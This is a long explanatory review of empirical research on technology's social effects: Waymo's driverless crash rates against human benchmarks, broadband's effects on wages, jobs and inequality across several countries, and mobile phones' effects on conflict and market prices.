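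Time of day also matters, because crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo cannot compare its taxis with human drivers at the same hours, since the human mileage data are annual averages. If its taxis do a larger share of their driving late at night than other cars do, the human benchmark is too low and the comparison is unfair to Waymo.

### Waymo's results by city

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The city figures below are injury crashes per million miles. The intervals are approximate and are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes each rate implies, with the benchmark taken as exact.

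| Area | Million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 62–78% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 87–93% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 55–74% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 71–92% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 74–95% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

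Waymo's crash rate varies fairly little between cities, but the benchmark rate for human drivers is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Most of the apparent difference in Waymo's performance between cities therefore comes from the benchmark. Measured against Los Angeles's benchmark, Waymo's crash reduction in San Francisco would be 73%.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, calculates human crash rates for the whole urban area around each city, also excluding freeways. It does not adjust for unreported crashes or for where Waymo drives. The table applies the reporting correction to the preprint's injury rates and compares the result with Waymo's benchmark, which gives a rough idea of how much the location matching contributes.

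| City | Human rate in Teoh and colleagues | With reporting correction | Waymo's benchmark | Benchmark divided by corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 1.0 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 1.0 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 | 1.6 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 | 3.6 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the reporting correction accounts for the whole difference. In San Francisco, the benchmark is still 3.6 times as high, probably in large part because Waymo drives mostly in the dense city, while the urban area also includes quieter suburbs. Differences in years and crash definitions may also contribute.

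With the unmatched rates, San Francisco's reduction would fall from 90% to about 64%, and the combined reduction in these four cities would fall from 82% to about 68%. The matched figure is fairer for a taxi that mostly drives downtown. But San Francisco accounts for more than half of the crashes that Waymo's method estimates for human drivers, so an error in its benchmark would noticeably change the combined result.

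Teoh and colleagues also made their own comparison of Waymo with human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the description of each Waymo incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than the human rate overall (95% interval 60 to 75%). It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin.

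The Austin figure is based on only two Waymo crashes, too few to show much, and the company's later record there is much better than the human benchmark. San Francisco's low figure is based on 25 crashes, so it is less likely to be due to chance. Streetsblog's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that it may reflect inconsistent police reporting, and the data on human drivers support this. About 53% of human drivers' recorded crashes in San Francisco involved an injury, compared with 43% in Los Angeles and 29% in Phoenix. Many minor crashes in San Francisco probably go unrecorded, which makes human drivers there look safer than they are. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's reductions in the three cities were between 76% and 81%, although Waymo had only 14 such crashes in total.

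So San Francisco is Waymo's best city in one analysis and its worst in the other, excluding Austin, which had only two crashes. Neither ranking is good evidence that the cars drive better or worse there. The evidence that Waymo has fewer crashes than human drivers is much stronger, because the result holds under both methods. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes Teoh and colleagues studied were empty, which makes Waymo look safer in the injury figures, but Waymo's data also show 82% fewer crashes in which any airbag deployed.

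### What a crash rate leaves out

Waymo's figures are rates per mile, so they do not include the harm from any additional driving. At the pooled rates, a Waymo trip that replaces a human-driven car trip should reduce injury crashes unless the taxi covers more than about 5.6 times the distance. A Waymo trip that replaces a train ride removes no human driving, so any crash risk it brings is new. Driverless taxis could therefore also add the kind of extra traffic that Barrios and colleagues blame for deaths after Uber's arrival, although each mile would be much safer than with a human driver.

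The figures also exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and they count only crashes. If several driverless cars entered a construction closure on a freeway and stopped without hitting anything, the 82% would stay the same, even though the same mistake could cause a crash another time.

The usual confidence intervals are also little help with this kind of hazard, because they treat crashes as independent events. Waymo's cars share software, so if one mishandles a road closure, others may too, whereas human drivers mostly make their own mistakes. A city considering freeway service would need to know how the cars respond to closures, police and road crews, which it can't learn from their injury rate on surface streets.

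## Broadband, wages and jobs

In the 1990s, many people hoped that the internet would make location matter less. A firm in a remote town could reach suppliers and customers as easily as one in a big city, so poorer areas might catch up with richer ones. Cairncross's book *The Death of Distance* (1997) helped popularise the idea. Economists have since studied how better connections affected wages and jobs. In the United States and Norway, the gains went mainly to places and workers that were already doing well. Studies of France and Africa have found gains for poorer or less educated people too, though the African evidence has not held up well.

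### American counties, 1995 to 2000

In *The Internet and Local Wages* (2009), Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein compared wage growth with business use of the internet in 2,743 American counties. Their data came from a commercial survey of nearly 87,000 private workplaces with more than 100 employees. They counted a workplace as an advanced user if it had invested in at least two of seven internet applications, such as online purchasing or technical support. Email and web browsing did not count.

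In the average county, 8.9% of workplaces were advanced users. This predicts only about 0.25 percentage points more wage growth over five years than in a county with none, while wages grew by about 20% over that period. But the link was much stronger in the 163 counties that in 1990 had more than 150,000 people and ranked in the top quarter for income, education and the share of firms in industries that use or produce a lot of information technology. Wages grew by 28.6% in those counties and by 20.5% in the others. The researchers attribute 6.5 points of the growth in the 163 counties to advanced internet use, but only 0.21 points in the others. By these estimates, advanced internet use would explain about three-quarters of the gap between the two groups, though the researchers say only "over half".

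The 163 counties made up 6% of the counties but held 42% of the American population. The gain therefore averaged about 0.6 points per county but about 2.9 points per person, and neither average is close to the gain in the 163 counties or in the others.

Forman and colleagues suggest that the leading counties gained more because they already had what firms needed to use the new technology. Installing and running the applications took skilled staff, and large cities had more specialists to hire. Firms with modern computer systems could also add internet functions fairly cheaply. No single advantage seems to have been enough, since the large gains appeared only in counties that had all of them. But the four features overlap so much that it is impossible to tell from the data which combinations matter.

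It is less clear why wages elsewhere barely responded. Firms may have wanted more skilled workers but been able to hire them from among the unemployed without raising pay. This would explain why internet use was strongly linked to wages in metropolitan counties with low unemployment and not in those with high unemployment. But more hiring should have raised employment, and outside the 163 counties employment showed no link with internet use. Competition may also have forced firms to pass their savings on to customers, or the investments may have done little for workers in those places.

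The main doubt is whether the internet caused the wage growth. Internet use was not linked to the wage gap between the two groups before 1996, when businesses began to adopt it widely, and the result does not depend on Silicon Valley. The researchers got similar results when they predicted a county's internet use from outside influences, such as how many programmers local firms employed in other counties. However, the technology boom of the late 1990s began at about the same time and favoured the same kinds of county, so the timing can't fully separate the effects of the two. The leading counties still had their gains in 2005, but the wage figures are not adjusted for differences in local living costs, so rents may have offset part of those gains.

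### Graduates and other workers in Norway

A county's average wage doesn't show which workers gained. In *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*, Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015) determined this from Norwegian records that link workers to their employers. In the late 1990s, Norway's parliament decided to bring broadband to every part of the country at a uniform price. Public money was limited, so the state-owned company Telenor installed the equipment gradually, and between 2001 and 2007 some municipalities got coverage years before others.

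The researchers used difference-in-differences to estimate the effects on wages and employment, measuring broadband access by the share of households covered in each municipality rather than by a simple yes or no. Cities tended to get broadband earlier until 2002, but otherwise the timing had no clear relationship with local industries, skills or earlier wage growth. The main results changed little when the researchers gave each municipality its own trend.

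The table gives the estimated effects of going from no coverage to full coverage, with standard errors in brackets.

| Education | Hourly wage | Employment rate |
|---|---|---|
| College degree | +2.0% (0.7) | +2.3 points (0.9) |
| High school diploma | −0.8% (0.6) | +0.4 points (0.3) |
| No high school diploma | −1.1% (0.3) | −0.4 points (0.2) |

Graduates gained in both pay and employment. Workers without a high school diploma lost some pay, but the change in their employment was not statistically significant. Neither change was significant for people whose education ended with high school. Combining the two groups without degrees gives an estimated fall in wages of 0.6%, which is not significant. So the evidence that broadband hurt less educated workers comes mainly from the fall in pay among those without a high school diploma.

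These losses are also relative to what people would have earned without broadband. Between 2001 and 2007, the average hourly wage of workers without degrees rose by about 16% after inflation, and it might have risen slightly more without broadband.

The estimates measure the effect of access to broadband, but a 10-point rise in household coverage led only another 2.3% of firms to adopt it. The firms that adopted it fastest tended to already have many graduates and computers, as the leading American counties did. Firms also seem to have kept most of the benefit at first. Akerman and colleagues estimate that only about 20% of the rise in graduates' productivity went into their pay.

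### Abstract and routine tasks

Economists call a technology *skill-complementary* if it makes skilled workers more productive relative to others. A common explanation for why computers have this effect is that they are good at routine tasks, which follow set rules, but help people with abstract ones, such as solving unfamiliar problems or negotiating. With a fast connection, an engineer can solve more problems by consulting colleagues and documents anywhere. A clerk who passes forms between offices may have less to do, because the forms can be sent electronically. Manual tasks such as cleaning change little.

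To test this explanation, Akerman and colleagues matched Norwegian occupations with ratings of the tasks they involve. For each type of task, they compared jobs at the 75th percentile with jobs at the 25th. A 10-percentage-point rise in broadband coverage increased wages in jobs that ranked higher for abstract tasks by 0.9% relative to those that ranked lower. It reduced relative wages by 0.2% in jobs that ranked higher for routine tasks, and had no detectable effect on relative wages in jobs that ranked higher for manual tasks.

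These estimates barely changed when the researchers allowed broadband to affect each education group differently. Workers' tasks therefore seem to matter independently of their education, and graduates gain partly because of the jobs they do. About two-thirds of Norwegian graduates in the data had professional or managerial jobs, compared with 14% of other workers. The evidence is only suggestive, since people in abstract jobs may differ from their colleagues in ways not reflected in their education or experience. The researchers also knew the occupations of only about half the workers in their wage data.

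### Inequality in French cities

In *Broadband Internet and Income Inequality*, Houngbonon and Liang (2021) found that broadband reduced income inequality in French cities. They studied about 4,400 cities and towns between 2009 and 2015. To help predict how many people subscribed, they used the share of households within 3 km of an internet exchange, since signals on telephone lines weaken with distance. They attribute the fall in inequality to growth in manual jobs, a category that includes waiters, cleaners, nurses, plumbers and delivery drivers. Poorer cities benefited more than richer ones, and the effects were significant in cities with a large service sector or fast connections.

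The researchers repeated the analysis for 94 French *départements*, which are larger administrative areas. A 10-percentage-point rise in the share of people with broadband lowered the Gini index, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, by about 0.007. It raised the income level below which the poorest tenth fall by about 9% and left the median income roughly unchanged.

Broadband plausibly raised incomes at the bottom, but the estimated effect is implausibly large. Subscriptions rose by about 18 points over the period, so the estimate implies that broadband alone raised these incomes by around 17% in six years. The 95% confidence interval for a 10-point rise runs from about 1% to 17%, so the true effect could be much smaller. Areas where most people live near an exchange may also have developed differently for other reasons. Liang works for Orange, which sells broadband in France,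 and this is another reason to want independent confirmation.

Other French research fits the Norwegian results better. *Technological Change and Domestic Outsourcing* (Bergeaud, Malgouyres and colleagues, 2020) found that broadband raised French firms' demand for highly skilled workers relative to others and led firms to outsource more work. According to Bocconi University's summary of this research, highly skilled workers generally earned more after their jobs were outsourced, while low-skilled workers earned less.

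The type of industry may matter too. In an earlier conference paper, *The Impact of Broadband Internet on Employment in France* (2018), Houngbonon and Liang found that broadband destroyed manufacturing jobs but not service jobs. A city full of restaurants and offices could therefore gain jobs from broadband while a factory town loses some.

Researchers have found a fall in inequality in China as well as in France. Wan, Hao and colleagues estimated that a Chinese government broadband programme lowered the Gini index within cities by 0.037, from a typical level of about 0.46.

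### Submarine cables in Africa

Between 2009 and 2012, ten new submarine cables reached Africa and replaced much slower connections to the rest of the world. *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (Hjort and Poulsen, 2019) studied the effects on jobs in 12 countries. It compared people living within about 560 metres of their country's fibre-optic network with people up to 11 km away, before and after a cable arrived. Employment rose 2.2 to 7.7 percentage points more among people close to the network, across three sets of surveys.

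Most of the new jobs were in skilled occupations, but people who had only finished primary school gained about as much as people with more education. Both findings can be true if firms train people without degrees for skilled jobs. Columbia Business School gives the example of Paga, a Nigerian payments company that hired many people for entry-level work and later prepared them for senior roles.

The published paper found no significant change in unskilled jobs, but a summary of an earlier draft, CDEP's *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Skilled Job Creation in Africa* (2017), reported that they declined. The World Bank's *Labor Data and Quantity/Quality Tradeoffs* points out that two of the paper's three survey sources, the Demographic and Health Surveys and Afrobarometer, are not known for their employment data.

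### Roodman's reanalysis

Roodman (2024), then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that most of these results depend on doubtful choices about geography. The Afrobarometer survey gave only place names, so Hjort and Poulsen had to work out the coordinates themselves. In seven of the nine countries, they put at least one place outside the national border. Roodman instead used coordinates from AidData, a research group whose staff had located each place twice, independently. The old and new coordinates agreed on whether a place was connected, unconnected or outside the study area only 70% of the time.

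He also restored some interviews that the original code had dropped by mistake, and in Afrobarometer he counted people who weren't looking for work as not employed. Together, these changes cut the Afrobarometer estimate from 7.7 points to 0.6. The estimate from the Demographic and Health Surveys fell by about a third, entirely because of the restored interviews.

Roodman's second objection was to the 560-metre limit. Hjort and Poulsen had chosen it as a reasonable reach for broadband over copper wires, but in 2012 Africa had 51 million wireless broadband subscriptions and only 2 million wired ones. The survey locations were also too imprecise for such a narrow zone. To protect privacy, the Demographic and Health Surveys shift their coordinates by up to 2 km in towns and usually up to 5 km in the countryside.

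Mobile coverage maps from 2014 show that the limit worked poorly. In the original Afrobarometer data, 52% of the people classed as connected had strong 3G coverage, compared with 69% of the comparison group. Roodman instead compared people within 11 km of the network with people 11 to 22 km away. With these zones and the new coordinates, the figures became 75% and 33%. He measured distance first from the fibre lines and then from the network's nodes, where local connections branch off, because a line can run past a village without serving it.

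The table shows the estimated effects on employment in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Survey | Original | Corrected data, original zones | Wider zones around lines | Wider zones around nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic and Health Surveys | 4.6 (1.4) | 3.0 (1.3) | 1.5 (1.4) | 2.3 (1.4) |
| Afrobarometer | 7.7 (3.6) | 0.6 (3.6) | 3.8 (4.6) | −2.6 (3.4) |
| South African labour force survey | 2.2 (0.8) | 2.5 (0.9) | −0.4 (1.0) | 0.0 (0.6) |
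| Combined | 3.6 (1.2) | 2.6 (0.7) | 0.4 (0.9) | 0.5 (0.9) |

The average effect remains clearly positive after the data are corrected and disappears only with the wider zones, so the choice of zone is the most important part of the dispute. Roodman's wider zones are unlikely to be diluting benefits confined to a narrow strip along the cables, because they match actual broadband coverage much better than the narrower ones.

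Roodman's third objection was to the satellite evidence. Hjort and Poulsen had found that connected areas became 2 to 3% brighter at night, which they took as a sign of economic growth. But the readings came from a different satellite from 2010, and the total light recorded worldwide jumped by more than half that year. Connected areas brightened between 2009 and 2010 in nearly every country, whichever year its cable arrived. After Roodman adjusted for the change of satellite, the estimated effect was about 1% around fibre lines and close to zero around nodes. He suspects that the new satellite still accounts for some of the remaining effect.

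The findings for firms also weakened. In Ethiopia, the finding that firms' employment rose held with the new coordinates but not with the wider zones. In the World Bank's surveys of firms, the estimates depended entirely on Nigeria, where the data recorded only which state a firm was in.

Sangnier (2023), in *A (partial) replication study of Hjort and Poulsen (2019)*, reran the original code and reproduced most of the results he had data to check. He could not reproduce the important finding that cables created mainly skilled jobs in South Africa. The published estimates were a rise of 1.4 points in skilled employment and a fall of 0.1 in unskilled employment, but Sangnier got rises of 1.2 and 1.0, neither of them significant. The original Afrobarometer estimate covered nine countries, and he found that it shrank by about 40% and lost its significance when South Africa was excluded.

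Hjort helped Roodman with the data and commented on a draft, but he and Poulsen do not appear to have published a reply. Roodman at first attributed the results largely to "geocoding errors", but in later versions he says more cautiously that the results change with different coordinates. His September 2025 revision keeps the main conclusions.

A small gain in employment remains possible. The combined estimate is 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −1.3 to +2.3, which excludes the original average of 3.6 but still includes a useful benefit. Most of the remaining gain comes from the Demographic and Health Surveys, where people who had finished primary school gained 3 to 4 points and people with higher education gained nothing. This fits the claim that less educated workers benefited, but those surveys were almost nine years apart on average, so many other things could have changed in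 places near the network.

The reanalysis leaves open whether fast internet affected jobs. Using the wider zones, Roodman could not detect a larger rise in internet speed or use near the network than further away. The speed data located users only by city, so they may have missed a real difference. But if the cables improved connections about equally in both zones, comparing the zones can't show how better connections affected employment.

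### How the same mechanism could have different results

Even if broadband always complements abstract work and replaces routine work, its effect on inequality depends on who does each kind of work and what they earn. Suppose it raises pay for abstract work by 2%, lowers pay for routine work by 1% and leaves manual pay unchanged. If routine workers are the lowest paid, the gap between top and bottom widens. If clerks do the routine work and earn more than cleaners, clerks fall further behind managers, but the gap between clerks and cleaners narrows.

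Houngbonon and Liang's classification of jobs resembles the second case, since it counts accountants and tax inspectors as routine workers. If firms and professionals who gain from broadband then spend more on deliveries, restaurants and building work, manual employment grows too. In a country with few clerical jobs, broadband has less routine work to replace, so new firms could more easily raise overall employment. If Hjort and Poulsen's original results were right, that would explain them.

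The Norwegian and French results may also differ because Akerman and colleagues estimated wages only for people with jobs, while Houngbonon and Liang looked at the distribution of income. If an unemployed person finds work as a courier, incomes at the bottom rise, but the average hourly wage of less educated workers may fall because the new courier earns less than most of them. Both results could then be true of the same city, and the evidence that broadband favoured skilled workers within French firms makes this more likely.

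The explanation matters for governments that subsidise broadband in poorer areas. Forman and colleagues expect such subsidies to achieve little without investment in skills and computers, but Houngbonon and Liang found the largest benefits in low-income cities. The American study measured the use of complex business software when few firms had it, while the French study measured ordinary broadband subscriptions a decade or more later. A poor town with a growing service sector may therefore gain more from broadband than the American results suggest, but a town that depends on routine office or factory work could lose jobs.

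## Mobile phones, markets and political violence

Mobile phones gave many people in places that had never had a landline their first way to talk directly to someone far away. Phones seem to have increased armed violence in Africa and reduced it in Iraq, although part of this difference probably comes from how researchers counted attacks. Phones also narrowed differences in food prices between markets in some places, while a text-message service for farmers elsewhere had very little effect.

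### More conflict in Africa, fewer attacks in Iraq

*Technology and Collective Action* (Pierskalla and Hollenbach, 2013) divides Africa into 10,674 squares of about 55 by 55 km. It combines phone companies' coverage maps with the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's list of deadly events, which comes largely from news reports. In 2007, 37% of the squares had phone coverage in at least part of their area, and in 2008, 3.3% had a recorded conflict event. The maps show where phones worked, not how much people used them.

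For a square with average characteristics and no coverage, the chance of conflict was about 1% a year. Coverage raised it by about 0.5 percentage points in the simplest model and by one to three points in models that allowed for differences between countries. A stronger test tracked the same squares from 2008 to 2010, which removes the influence of features that don't change, such as mountains. In this test, gaining coverage raised the chance of conflict by 1.2 points, with a standard error of 0.5. The share of squares with coverage grew by less than six points in that period, so this estimate depends on relatively few squares.

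Pierskalla and Hollenbach also used the quality of each country's regulation to predict its mobile coverage. With this method, they estimated that coverage raised the chance of conflict in a square by 29 percentage points, almost nine times the share of squares that had any conflict. This estimate is too large to be believable, and countries with better regulators probably differ in other ways that affect conflict.

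Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, found by contrast that new mobile phone towers reduced attacks in Iraq. They used the locations and start dates of 2,416 towers belonging to Zain, the largest operator, and the American-led coalition's records of about 169,000 attacks between 2004 and 2009. They compared changes in the number of towers in each of 63 districts with changes in attacks there a month later. In their strictest model, an increase of one standard deviation in new towers (1.8 towers) reduced attacks by about 10%, though the estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The effect faded after about two months.

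Their second test is more convincing because it compares new towers that brought coverage to an area with those that only added capacity where phones already worked. If Zain had just tended to build where violence was about to fall, attacks should have dropped around both kinds. Shapiro and Weidmann counted attacks within 4 km of urban towers and 12 km of rural ones for 120 days before and after each tower started working. Around towers whose area was at least half newly covered, attacks fell by 0.67 per fifteen days relative to the other towers. This is probably the "about 40 percent" reduction they report in their introduction.

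Most of that fall was in attacks with homemade bombs (IEDs), even though phones gave insurgents new ways to set them off. Mortar fire and other indirect attacks rose slightly. Shapiro and Weidmann suggest that insurgents switched to weapons they could fire from outside the area with phone coverage, where residents were less likely to see and report them.

### How phones help fighters and informers

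Phones help fighters coordinate attacks, but they also help civilians inform on the fighters. Shapiro and Siegel, in *Coordination and security*, built a model to work out which effect is stronger. The rebels choose how much violence to commit, and the community then decides how much to tell the government. The probability that the government controls the area is

$$p=\gamma(i+e)$$

where *i* is what civilians tell it, *e* is what it learns in other ways, such as intercepting calls, and *γ* is how well it turns information into control.

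Informing helps the government win, which spares the community the rebels' violence, but informers risk punishment. If people weigh gains and losses in simple proportion, they inform once violence exceeds a limit:

$$\bar v=n-g+\frac{(1-\alpha)r}{\gamma}$$

Here *n* is how much the community prefers the rebels, *g* is the value of government services, *r* is the punishment for informing, and *α* is the chance that a phone lets an informer avoid that punishment. Safer informing lowers the limit, but easier coordination makes attacks take less effort, so the rebels want to commit more of them.

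Suppose *n* − *g* is 1, *r* is 2, and phones raise *α* from 0 to 0.5. Suppose also that the rebels would choose 8 units of violence if nobody informed, and that phones raise this to 10. If the rebels would rather hold back than have people inform on them, the results are:

| Government | Limit without phones | Limit with phones | Violence without phones | Violence with phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
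| Strong (*γ* = 0.5) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Weak (*γ* = 0.1) | 21 | 11 | 8 | 10 |

Under the strong government, phones reduce violence because the rebels have to keep it below the level at which people would inform on them. The threat is enough, even if nobody calls in a tip. Under the weak government, informing achieves so little that people would do it only at levels of violence higher than the rebels want. Phones then affect violence only by making coordination easier, so violence rises.

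Pierskalla and Hollenbach explain the contrast with Iraq in much the same way. They argue that many African governments were less able than the coalition to monitor calls or fight insurgents, and that few ran programmes for informers. But Shapiro and Siegel designed their model for governments that could hold territory if they knew enough about the rebels. They say it does not suit wars against very weak states, such as the conflict in the Democratic Republic of Congo, so the second row applies the model somewhat beyond its intended scope.

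### When insurgents attack phone towers

The model predicts that insurgents will attack phone towers when residents stay quiet mainly because they fear punishment, the government can act on tips, and the insurgents can manage without phones. It predicts that they will protect towers when they need phones to coordinate and have little to fear from informers.

Afghanistan fits the first description fairly well. The Taliban destroyed some towers and ordered companies to switch others off at night so that villagers could not call in tips. Shapiro and Siegel doubt that phones helped the Taliban much, since fighters may have avoided them for fear of interception. The Taliban often demanded only a night-time shutdown, which suggests that they saw some benefit in daytime service or didn't want to anger residents by removing it.

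In Iraq, insurgents attacked water and electricity networks but spared the phone network, and they threatened companies that were slow to put up masts. This is puzzling if phone coverage reduced their attacks. Shapiro and Siegel suggest that the insurgents misjudged this effect. Al-Qaeda in Iraq and the Taliban may also have had different aims. Al-Qaeda in Iraq wanted to provoke reprisals that would push Sunnis to mobilise, so it could benefit if ordinary people found it easier to organise. The Taliban may have been trying to build support slowly without attracting government repression.

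The model also allows a simpler explanation. Insurgents can be better off with phones even if they carry out fewer attacks, provided each attack takes few enough resources. So whether insurgents protect or destroy phone towers is weak evidence of how phones affect the level of violence.

### Later evidence from Africa and Afghanistan

Ackermann, Awaworyi Churchill and Smyth (2021), in *Mobile phone coverage and violent conflict*, used squares of the same size as Pierskalla and Hollenbach's, but with monthly data for 32 African countries from 2008 to 2018. Coverage raised the chance of conflict in the following month by 0.28 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 0.39%. The increase came from non-state conflict, meaning fighting between armed groups other than the government. This makes some sense, since phones help both sides organise, while the government is less likely to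 be gathering tips against either.

In an unfinished draft, *Mobile Phone Access and Insurgent Violence*, Gonzalez (2022) calculated how strong the phone signal should have been in every square kilometre of Afghanistan in 2012, given the towers and the terrain. He then compared squares where the predicted signal was just above the minimum a phone needs with squares where it was just below. Coverage reduced the chance of any attack by 2.4 percentage points, from about 4%.

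Small differences in terrain can determine which squares get a signal, so the comparison roughly resembles an experiment. But near the threshold, the covered squares averaged almost 1,500 metres above sea level and the uncovered ones about 800. Gonzalez adjusts for elevation and slope, although terrain affects fighting in many ways. He also chose the exact threshold partly because attacks dropped visibly there, which makes a large estimate more likely. Local Taliban commanders often had towers switched off, so some places with a predicted signal had no service part of the time.

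Gonzalez also compared villages of two Pashtun tribal groups. President Hamid Karzai and many government officials were Durrani, while much of the Taliban's leadership, according to Gonzalez, was Ghilzai. The model predicts a smaller benefit in Ghilzai villages, where people would tolerate more violence before informing. The table shows the estimated change in the chance of an attack within 2 km of a village, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

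| Type of attack | Durrani villages | Ghilzai villages |
|---|---|---|
| Any | −14.4 (6.5) | +1.2 (8.4) |
| Direct fire | −11.8 (6.6) | −9.7 (8.5) |
| IED | −22.6 (7.0) | −1.2 (7.8) |
| Indirect fire | −12.8 (7.3) | +9.6 (6.6) |

These results don't support the claim in the draft's abstract that the effect is robust even where people favoured the insurgents. They don't firmly establish a difference between the groups either. If the errors are independent, the gap for all attacks is about 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The gaps for IEDs and indirect fire are a little over two standard errors, while the estimates for direct fire are almost the same in both groups.

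### Different places or different methods

| Study | Area | Estimated effect of coverage | Relative to the usual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierskalla and Hollenbach | Africa | +1.2 points a year | About a third more |
| Ackermann and colleagues | 32 African countries | +0.28 points a month | About 70% more |
| Shapiro and Weidmann | Iraq | −0.67 attacks per fifteen days | About 40% fewer |
| Gonzalez | Afghanistan | −2.4 points in 2012 | About 60% less |

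The studies that found a fall in violence used military records of attacks, while Pierskalla and Hollenbach relied mainly on news reports. Journalists are less likely to hear about an attack if nobody nearby can phone. Suppose conflict occurs in 4% of squares with phone coverage and 4% of squares without it, and the news reports include 80% of these cases where there is coverage and 50% where there isn't. The data would show conflict in 3.2% of covered squares and 2% of the others. Coverage would seem to increase conflict by 1.2 percentage points, the same as Pierskalla and Hollenbach's estimate, even if it caused no violence. Following the same squares over time does not remove this bias, because reporting improves when coverage arrives.

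Weidmann (2016), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, tested for reporting bias in Afghanistan by checking which attacks in a military database had also appeared in the international news. Attacks in areas with mobile phone coverage were more likely to be reported. When he used only the reported attacks, phones seemed to increase violence, but when he used the full military records, they had no effect. Both results are for the same place, so the difference between them comes from the data used.

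Weidmann then looked for similar signs of reporting bias in the African data. A massacre will probably make the news with or without a phone signal, so reporting bias should matter less for deadlier events. The estimated effect of phones shrank as events became deadlier, and Weidmann concluded that bias could explain much of it. Hollenbach and Pierskalla replied in *A Re-Assessment of Reporting Bias in Event-Based Violence Data* that they found no strong evidence that bias explained all of it, which is compatible with Weidmann's conclusion. They had also pointed out that the effect was weaker far from capital cities, where journalists would presumably depend most on phones.

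The studies also measured different outcomes. In Africa, researchers estimated whether a square had any conflict. In Iraq, 1,787 of the 1,859 tower areas had at least one attack, so almost all the variation was in the number of attacks. Shapiro and Siegel raise the possibility that phones make it easier to start an armed campaign but reduce attacks once it is under way. Both results could then be right, even if phones worked the same way in Africa and Iraq.

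Comparisons within one country are a better test of whether places differ, because the data and method stay the same. In Iraq, the estimated reduction in attacks was much larger in Sunni districts than in Shia and Kurdish ones. Sunni districts had more attacks to prevent, but Shapiro and Weidmann say the proportional reduction was also larger there. They argue that insurgents in these districts were best able to punish informers, so people gained most from a safer way to inform. The estimate covers only 11 districts and is imprecise, but it fits the model, as do Gonzalez's estimates for IEDs.

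The size of mobile phones' effect on political violence probably varies with local politics. The evidence that phones increase violence in some places and reduce it in others is much weaker, because nobody has shown both results with the same kind of data. The fall in violence in Iraq is better established than the rise in Africa.

### Fish in Kerala and grain in Niger

Sellers can also use phones to find out where prices are high. Jensen (2007), in *The Digital Provide*, studied sardine fishermen in Kerala, in southern India. Fish spoils quickly and the beach markets opened for only a few hours, so a boat could usually visit only one market a day, and most crews went to their home beach. Some beaches had more fish than buyers, while buyers a few kilometres away went without.

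Mobile service reached three stretches of the coast at different times between 1997 and 2001. The signal extended far enough out to sea for crews to call ahead, and roughly a third of them began selling at other beaches. In each region, price differences between beaches shrank sharply soon after service began. Fishermen threw away 5 to 8% of the catch before phones and almost none afterwards. Their profits rose by about 8%, while consumers paid about 4% less. Both could gain because less fish went to waste. Three regions is a small sample, but it is unlikely that something else changed prices just as phones reached each one.

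In *Information from Markets Near and Far*, Aker (2010) found a smaller effect in Niger, where the arrival of mobile phones between 2001 and 2006 reduced differences in grain prices between markets by 10 to 16%. The reduction was larger between markets with high transport costs, where checking prices in person had been most expensive for traders.

### Text messages in Maharashtra

*Impact of SMS-Based Agricultural Information on Indian Farmers* (Fafchamps and Minten, 2012) reports a randomized trial in 100 villages in Maharashtra, in western India. Some farmers received Reuters Market Light, a commercial service that sent crop prices, weather forecasts and farming advice by text message. There was some evidence that these farmers slightly changed where they sold their crops. On average, the service had no significant effect on the prices farmers received or on their losses from storms.

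This finding is consistent with the results from Kerala and Niger. Jensen and Aker compared places with a phone network to places without one, whereas the farmers in Maharashtra already had phones and could call a trader or a relative. The trial therefore measured the benefit of text messages to people with phones, and provides little evidence about the benefit of phones themselves. The studies also measured different outcomes. Fafchamps and Minten looked at the prices individual farmers received, while Jensen and Aker looked at price differences between markets. Those differences can narrow without raising the average price, because sellers gain where prices were low and lose where they were high.

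### When price information is useful

Price information is valuable only if it might change where someone sells. With a local price *p*₁, a price elsewhere *p*₂ and an extra travel cost *t*, knowing both prices before choosing is worth

$$V=E[\max(p_1,\,p_2-t)]-\max(E[p_1],\,E[p_2]-t)$$

Suppose fish sells for either 4 or 10 rupees a kilo at each of two beaches. The two prices are equally likely and independent between beaches, and the trip to the other beach costs 2 rupees a kilo. A crew that doesn't know the prices sells at its home beach and earns 7 rupees a kilo on average. A crew that knows them travels when the price is 4 at home and 10 at the other beach, which happens a quarter of the time and earns an extra 4 rupees a kilo after the cost of the trip. Knowing the prices therefore raises average income by 1 rupee a kilo, or 14%.

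The same information doesn't help the crew if the two prices always move together, or if the crew has to sell to a particular buyer, for instance because it owes him money. A text message also adds nothing if the crew has already learned the price by calling a friend.

Perishability matters because a fisherman can't wait for a better price, while a farmer can store millet and try again the following week. Aker and Fafchamps (2015) found signs of this within Niger in *Mobile Phone Coverage and Producer Markets*. Phone coverage reduced differences in the price farmers received for cowpeas by about 6%, but had no such effect for millet or sorghum, which keep better. Aker's earlier result for grain came from prices in traders' markets, so storage may protect farmers from local price swings without helping the traders who move grain between towns.

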